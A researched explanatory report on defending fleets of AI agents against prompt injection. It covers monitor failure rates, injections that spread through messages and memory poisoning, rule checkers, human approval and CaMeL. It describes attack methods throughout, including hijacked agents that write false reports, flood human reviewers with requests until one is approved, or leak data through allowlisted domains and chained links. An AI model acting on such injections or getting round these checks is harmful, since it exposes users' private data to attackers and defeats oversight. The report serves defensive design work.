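The table compares some arrangements under three assumptions: every agent would obey the email, each monitor misses 5.7% of attack emails, and a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same text.

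| Arrangement | Chance that any agent is hijacked | Chance that all 1,000 are | Average number hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One monitor for all agents** | 5.7% | 5.7% | 57 |
| **Four independent monitors, each for 250 agents** | 21% | 0.001% | 57 |
| **Two independent monitors, both checking every agent** | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3 |
| **The same two monitors with a correlation of 0.5** | 3.0% | 3.0% | 30 |

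Dividing the fleet among four monitors makes a total failure very unlikely but gives the attacker four chances to find a weak monitor. This helps if the operator could survive losing 250 agents but not 1,000, though it increases the risk if a single hijacked agent could expose the whole customer list.

These odds also assume that the attacker sends one email chosen without knowledge of the monitor. An attacker who has tested emails on the monitor can send every agent one that gets past it. If many companies use the same product, the same email works against all of them.

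Checking every agent with two different monitors reduces the average damage, but it can cause more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, and either can raise an alarm, the fleet's 800 false alarms a day could become as many as 1,600. The company also has to pay for the second model, share its data with another supplier and maintain two sets of rules.

The computing cost depends on the model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the leading general models cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages. The team's own small scanner cost $0.18 and wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of clean pages, depending on the format. The team trained it on pages from the same collection as the test, so it may do worse elsewhere. But a company could run it alongside a larger model for almost nothing extra.

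A different model may also be less accurate. On one of Kohli's three sets of sentences, the best of nine judges was right 84% of the time, while a majority vote of all nine was right 78% of the time. If a company moves half its agents to a weaker monitor for variety, the loss in accuracy could outweigh the benefit.

### Spread through messages and memory

An injection can reach agents that never read the original email or web page. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how this could happen with OpenClaw, agent software that connects to chat apps, files and the command line. An attacker posts an ordinary-looking message in a public Slack channel, with an instruction hidden in invisible characters. When anyone in the channel asks an agent to summarise the recent conversation, the agent reads the hidden instruction too. If a hijacked agent repeats the instruction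 in its own messages, it can hijack others, as simulated agents did in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red.

Whether such an injection spreads or dies out depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent hijacks. If each one writes to 50 others, and agents obey the injection 10% of the time when it reaches them, each hijacks about 5 more without a monitor. A monitor with a 5.7% chance of missing each message, independently of the others, would reduce that to about 0.3, and the outbreak would soon end. But the text that hijacked the first agent has already got past the monitor. If the fleet shares that monitor and the agents copy the text exactly, it will probably get past at every step, and each hijacked agent will still hijack about 5 more.

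Many agents save notes about a user's preferences and past work and read them in later sessions, so an injection stored in these notes can affect those sessions too. Planting a false fact or an instruction in the notes is called memory poisoning. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) includes conversation history and cached data among the places where a harmful instruction can survive.

In the picnic example, the caterer's hidden line might instruct the agent to save a note that her address is approved for all event documents. Weeks later, the manager asks the agent to share the guest list with "the approved contacts". A scanner that checks only new emails would miss the note, and an action reviewer may mistake it for the manager's own instruction. The company could reduce this risk by scanning notes before the agent saves them and recording the source of each one. In IT Pro's *What is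 memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia recommends recording sources and setting expiry dates for unverified memories.

Most of the evidence for both kinds of spread comes from laboratory tests and simulations like OpenAI's. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) cites tests in which researchers read and altered the memories of OpenClaw agents. Kasabji says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations have come from researchers.

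### Measurements from Moltbook

The best measurements of hostile text among real agents come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model marked 3,378 of the posts (1.5%) as malicious, and a security expert reviewed those. They included attempts to steal passwords, commands for agents to run on their users' computers, and requests to install untrusted add-ons.

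An agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have had about a 77% chance of reading at least one malicious post. However, the 3,378 malicious posts include ordinary scams as well as prompt injections. The company's headline figure, that 18.3% of posts were harmful, is less useful here because most of those posts were only manipulative in tone, a category that the researchers admit may be too broad.

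*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) uses a list of words to identify posts with commands, links or other language that might prompt an agent to act, and counts 18.4% of 39,026 posts. This is nearly identical to the previous figure but measures something different. The count would include a helpful tutorial, for example, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

10a Labs found two spam campaigns on Moltbook, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. It measured what agents could have read, but not whether any of them obeyed it. People could also post through agent accounts, so agents didn't necessarily write the posts. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people will flood a network of agents with hostile text, but it doesn't show an injection spreading from agent to agent.

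### Checking the monitor

A company can test its monitor by planting harmless injections in its agents' inboxes and files, such as an instruction to send a dummy document to an address the company owns. If it records the result for each layer separately, it can measure whether the layers fail together. When two layers each miss 10% of attacks, both should miss about 2 of 200 planted attacks if their failures are independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their failures is 0.5.

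Each page with a planted injection should be paired with a copy that lacks only the injection. Chen and colleagues did this for every attacked page, so that a monitor could not score well by recognising the topic or style of those pages. The clean copies also show how often the monitor flags the same material when it is harmless.

Planted tests measure only the attacks that someone thought to plant. In the experiment with seven agents, the original injections, most of them from real websites, succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After the automated attacker revised them, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. A company that replayed only the originals would have concluded that all seven agents were fairly safe.

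A monitor's training data may also include the attacks used to test it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* checked for this by searching guards' training data for the opening words of known test attacks. Enough published information was available to search for only two of the guards. A company that writes its own test injections and keeps them private avoids much of this problem.

People can also check the monitor by reviewing a sample of its decisions. Biswas found that reviewing only the cases where the monitor was least certain would overlook the worst errors, because the three guards gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks. Reviewers therefore need to include some items that the monitor passed with very high confidence, even though nearly all of these will be harmless.

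The company should also count the cases in which the monitor gave no verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages in the *BrowseSafe++* test. In the jailbreak study, the model that judged whether attacks had worked refused to answer 240 times. A second model judged 167 of those attacks successful, so counting the refusals as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

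The human reviewer also makes mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one author label 618 responses from that study without knowing the first model's verdicts. The author counted 494 successful attacks, of which the model had recognised 69%. They deliberately oversampled difficult cases, so the model's usual performance was probably better. But when the author relabelled 124 of the responses, 9 labels changed. A company that relies on one reviewer can't easily tell the monitor's errors from the reviewer's.

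Using models to label the test material saves this human work but can hide failures that the monitors share. Chen and colleagues began with pages that a language model or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged as suspicious. They then had three models vote twice on each page and kept the real-world injections that received at least four of the six votes. GPT-5.5 was one of the voters and later one of the monitors under test. An injection that all of these models missed would not have entered the collection, so the test could not reveal that a monitor had missed it too.

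## Fixed limits on what a hijacked agent can do

Testing helps a company learn which attacks its monitors miss, but the monitors will still miss some. Many security specialists therefore advise designing each agent as if an injection will one day hijack it. The attacker's gains then depend on fixed rules, which are limits that ordinary software enforces outside any language model.

### The case against relying on detection

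David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing authority the attacker lacks. The email agent in the picnic example is one, because it can open the office's files and the caterer can't. Developers can repair most confused deputies, but David C thinks they can't repair a language model. He advises them to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

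He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level while it processes text from that person. An agent reading the caterer's email could then do only what the caterer could do, so it couldn't open the seating plan.

Contest results support the assumption that some attack will work. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against each model. Some of these attacks also worked on other models, and those that had beaten the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

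*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 products and features, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had shown that an injection could steal data. The vendors fixed almost all of these weaknesses quickly, usually by closing the route the data took out of the system, without waiting for a model that could recognise every injection.

NIST wrote in August 2026 that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped for the security problems of agents. In October it published ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), NIST states in them that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and calls for deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology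 don't yet fully meet all ten.

Specialists from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance that Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises. They consider default-deny for tool calls the most important design choice, meaning that software blocks every call that a rule doesn't expressly allow. They would also filter data before the model receives it. If the office manager can't open the payroll file, her agent shouldn't be able to either, whatever is in its prompt.

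AWS sells tools for this kind of control, so it has an interest in recommending them, but other practitioners have reached similar conclusions by attacking agents. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that when NVIDIA's red team exploited an agent, it usually found the same gaps: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run any code, nothing limited its outgoing connections, or it could read passwords in plain text. A fixed rule could have narrowed each of these gaps without anyone having to recognise an attack.

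The best argument for fixed limits is that they don't depend on how an attack is worded. A monitor's miss rate comes from tests on particular attacks and can change with a new model or a more patient attacker. If software prevents an agent from sending email outside the company, the caterer's wording makes no difference. However, this limit covers only that one route and depends on the software having no gaps.

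### Three risky properties

The picnic attack uses an agent that has access to private data (the seating plan), reads untrusted content (the caterer's email, which carries the injection), and can communicate with the outside world (to send the plan out). Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the attack.

The combination often arises by accident. A user may connect one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, each of which looks safe alone. A single tool can also have all three properties. Even loading an image from a web address can leak data, because the request for the image can contain the stolen text.

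Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must not work without supervision, which can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal data, such as an injected instruction to delete the company's files.

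The office could apply the rule to the email agent in three ways. It could let the agent read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A but makes the agent useless for dealing with new caterers. It could remove B by keeping the agent away from real mailboxes and files, which might suit a test system. Or it could restrict C by letting the agent send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Only the last option would leave most offices with a useful assistant.

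An agent can also change its permissions during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first researches a topic on the open web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any injection it picked up on the web is still in its prompt, but the agent cannot send those files out.

The rule has gaps even when developers follow it. An attacker may control a trusted sender's account. Memory poisoning can also carry an injection into a later session that should contain only trusted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that, at a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security called the rule a helpful heuristic rather than a complete defence. He said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. Meta says the rule aims at the worst consequences of an injection, and warns that a user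 may approve a dangerous action without thinking.

### An agent as an untrusted component

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares AI detection, fixed rules and human approval against the same attacks. The November study uses 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, some of which send messages, change settings or control industrial equipment. An attack counts as successful if the agent does anything with a tool that the user's request did not authorise. A separate program applies this standard to every defence.

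The researchers built four versions of a rule checker, an ordinary program that allows or blocks each tool call. The simplest allows only the tools on a list. Two others also examine the details of a call, such as the recipient of an email, and one of these is hardened against attempts to disguise those details. The strictest version is "capability-bound", which means that each task comes with permission for particular actions, such as sending a message to one named address. This version also stops confidential data from leaving.

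The researchers tested each checker on 33 variants of the attacks. They then simulated the worst case, a fully hijacked model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant. They rated the harm of actions from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or above as severe.

| Defence | Attack variants admitted | Simulated attacks that succeeded | Simulated runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
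| **Marked outside text and an AI detector** | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
| **List of permitted tools** | 27 of 33 | 92% | 62% |
| **Naive checks on details** | 18 of 33 | 92% | 62% |
| **Hardened checks on details** | 6 of 33 | 62% | 8% |
| **Capability-bound checks** | 1 of 33 | 23% | 0.0% |

The naive checker let through three times as many variants as the hardened one, but the two performed equally well in simulation against attackers who didn't vary the details of their calls. An ordinary test could therefore give a company false confidence in a poor rule checker.

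The attacks that got past the strictest version made the agent use permitted actions dishonestly, such as by writing a false statement in a report the user had asked for. No check on the recipient or file name can establish whether the report's contents are true.

The researchers acknowledge that the low figures, including the 0.0%, are partly built into the design, because the checker enforced the same permissions that the scoring program used to decide what counted as an attack. The results show that a complete set of rules can contain even a fully hijacked model, but not that a company could write a complete set for its own agents. When the researchers gave each rule only an 80% chance of being present, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 60% it rose to 3.21.

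The AI detector's failure in the simulation also follows partly from the researchers' assumption that detection would weaken as the attacker kept trying.

### Tracking untrusted data

A person can sometimes judge what a rule checker can't, such as whether a report is accurate, but it is difficult to choose which actions to show them. Aljumaily and colleagues used taint tracking, which marks a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted material. The agent needs approval only for severe actions until then, and for almost anything that writes, sends or changes something afterwards.

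In the simulation, asking people to approve only severe actions added nothing to the strictest checker, because the checker had already blocked every severe attack. Adding approvals triggered by tracking cut successful attacks by the hijacked model from 23% to 9% and average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but it also produced 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. If 1,000 agents each did ten ordinary tasks a day, people would receive 5,700 requests a day, which would take about 48 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

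The company can avoid some of that work by relying almost entirely on tracking to trigger requests. In another set of simulated runs, this reduced requests from 0.56 to 0.38 per task, and harm stayed at about 0.2. But the simulation assumed that only 40% of ordinary tasks involved untrusted material. An email agent reads untrusted material in almost every task, so its session would nearly always be tainted and tracking would do little to reduce the requests.

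### Flooding the human approver

Without a rule checker, every run ended in a severe action despite the human approval step, because the hijacked model kept asking until the simulated reviewer said yes.

The researchers calculated the reviewer's chance of catching a harmful request as

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

Here L is the average number of requests per ordinary task and represents fatigue, while k is the number of earlier requests or attempts by the attacker. When L is 0.6, the reviewer catches about 74% of harmful requests at first and about 36% once k reaches 10.

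Fatigue was not the main problem, because 92.6% of runs still ended in a severe action when the researchers removed both fatigue and the effect of repeated requests. In those runs, the reviewer caught harmful requests at a constant rate of 90%. At that rate, a reviewer has about a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25 independent harmful requests.

The remedy is a fixed limit on the number of requests an agent can make in a run. Once the agent reaches it, software denies all further requests. The table shows the limit's effect without a rule checker.

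| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| **2** | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| **4** | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| **8** | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| **No limit** | 100% | 99.5% |

These figures probably overstate how well human review works. A reviewer who did no better than Anthropic's testers would approve a hijacked agent's first request about 86% of the time. A cap on requests helps only if the reviewer reads the few that remain. The researchers therefore rely on the rule checker to prevent severe actions, and use people for cases the rules can't resolve.

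NIST has proposed a related way to reduce approvals. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), the agency points to work on a "flight plan", a range of actions that a person approves before the agent starts. Software stops the agent if it leaves that range. The person makes one careful decision instead of dozens of quick ones, but has to predict which actions the task will require.

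### The rules on two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the 13 tasks with two real language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small and fairly old. Each model faced 156 attacks per defence. These tests did not include human approval or taint tracking, so the evidence for those two defences comes only from simulation.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B / 7B) | Ordinary tasks finished (1.5B / 7B) |
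|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| **Warning in the prompt** | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| **Marked outside text and an AI detector** | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| **Capability-bound checks** | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |
| **Capability-bound checks, marked text and a detector** | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

The fixed rules worked well. With them in place, the larger model still tried to carry out the attacker's instruction 84% of the time, but the checker stopped most of those attempts. Across the two models, 14 attacks got past the checker, all in one task where the agent had to write a status report and the injection made it write a false one. Each task had 12 attacks, so the larger model's 8% attack success rate means that the checker stopped none of the attacks in that task and all of those in the other twelve. The rate therefore depends on how many such tasks the researchers included,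 and is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

The detector did much better than in the simulation. On the larger model it stopped every attack, including the false reports, so it beat the fixed rules. This contradicts the assumption that such defences always fail against a persistent attacker. However, nobody revised the attack texts to get past the detector.

Without the rules, the smaller model did something unauthorised in 40% of ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. Blocking those mistakes probably explains why it unexpectedly finished more of its work with the rules in place. Adding the detector lowered the share again, but the exact percentages are uncertain because each defence had only 78 ordinary runs.

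### CaMeL

In the study's taint tracking, one email from a stranger makes the whole session suspect. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead tracks each piece of data separately. It also prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's steps.

Suppose the office manager asks the agent to send the caterer the document she requested by email. In CaMeL, a first model receives only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the caterer's latest message, extracts the name of the document, opens that document and sends it to her. Because the model writes these steps before anything untrusted reaches the system, the hidden line in the caterer's email can't add a step.

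A second model then reads the email to extract the document's name. It has no tools, so an injection can't make it send or delete anything. But the injection can still make it return the wrong name, such as "seating plan".

The software that runs the program therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, it checks this information against the security policy. The policy might allow the agent to send a document outside the office only if the manager named the document or the recipient already had access to it. The name "seating plan" came from the caterer's email, so the software would block the message or ask the manager.

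The same rule would interrupt the manager if the caterer had honestly asked for a map of the park. The design also makes some tasks difficult because the first model must plan without reading the material. If the manager asks the agent to "do whatever is on the list Tom sent", the steps are in Tom's email, which the first model can't read.

According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. The security guarantee applies only to what the policy covers, and someone still has to write a sensible policy. An injection could still put a false statement into a summary.

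No widely used agent product had adopted CaMeL when SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* appeared in 2026. The article, by an author at the security company Sophos, lists Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI among the products without it. The author knew of no version of CaMeL ready for commercial use.

Companies have adopted simpler limits, such as Codex's sandbox. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests so that an injection can't easily send data to an attacker. An injection can still reach the model and distort its answer. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed the feature because no language model decides what data can leave. OpenAI's head of security said Lockdown Mode was meant for people at higher risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

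### Gaps nobody foresaw

Software applies a fixed rule exactly as someone wrote it, including any mistakes. Willison's collection contains several cases in which researchers stole data without breaking the rule meant to protect it. In January 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude Cowork could contact only internet domains on an approved list. The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account, and researchers used that service to take the user's files.

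In July, Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule that limited which web pages the Claude chat assistant could open. The rule blocked addresses that the model made up but allowed links from pages it had already fetched. By arranging those links, Paul got the assistant to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. In an earlier case, researchers registered an expired domain that was still on a list of trusted sites at the software company Salesforce.

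Fogel adds that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

A monitor might notice such an attack without a rule that describes it. For example, an assistant that follows a long chain of odd links to answer a simple question looks strange, even if each link is permitted. In the tests on real models, the detector also caught the false reports that the fixed rules could not.

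Still, a company can close a known gap in a rule more reliably than it can correct a monitor's judgement. Anthropic ended Paul's attack by removing the assistant's ability to follow links from fetched pages. A monitor retrained on the same attack might still have missed a reworded version. The advantage is smaller for gaps that no friendly researcher has found, and a company that doesn't monitor its agents may never learn that someone is exploiting such a gap.

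### Agents that need all three properties

The second objection is that fixed limits forbid much of what people want agents to do. A useful email assistant reads messages from strangers, looks things up in private files and sends replies. An SC Media article describes this dangerous combination as necessary for a useful agent, and its author knows of trial projects that failed because the agents were too restricted. A sandbox doesn't remove the danger, because an agent that legitimately holds a password and has internet access can still leak the password from inside the sandbox.

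Meta admits that some uses people want don't fit its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. For these uses it is researching "oversight agents", which are AI monitors, so the rule could end up depending on detection even though it was meant to make detection less important.

US government departments disagree about requiring constant human approval instead. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that at an October event, an official at Customs and Border Protection insisted on keeping a person involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that his department had the staff to do so at every step. He preferred to give agents fewer privileges than the employees who use them have, and to monitor the agents continuously.

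Anthropic's results have encouraged some people to think better models and monitors can make the combination safe. None of the 720 attacks on each Claude model succeeded in auto mode, and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it, but he responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. His caution is reasonable, because those attacks had almost never worked on the Claude models even without auto mode.

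Most advocates of fixed limits would still use monitors. David C wants organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, and Fogel wants monitoring that works as fast as the agents do. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends software that automatically suspends an agent when its behaviour crosses a threshold. It advises collecting at least 30 days of normal activity to set those thresholds, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that the agents are already working during that month, and that default-deny is the only control in that period that doesn't depend on knowing what normal activity is.
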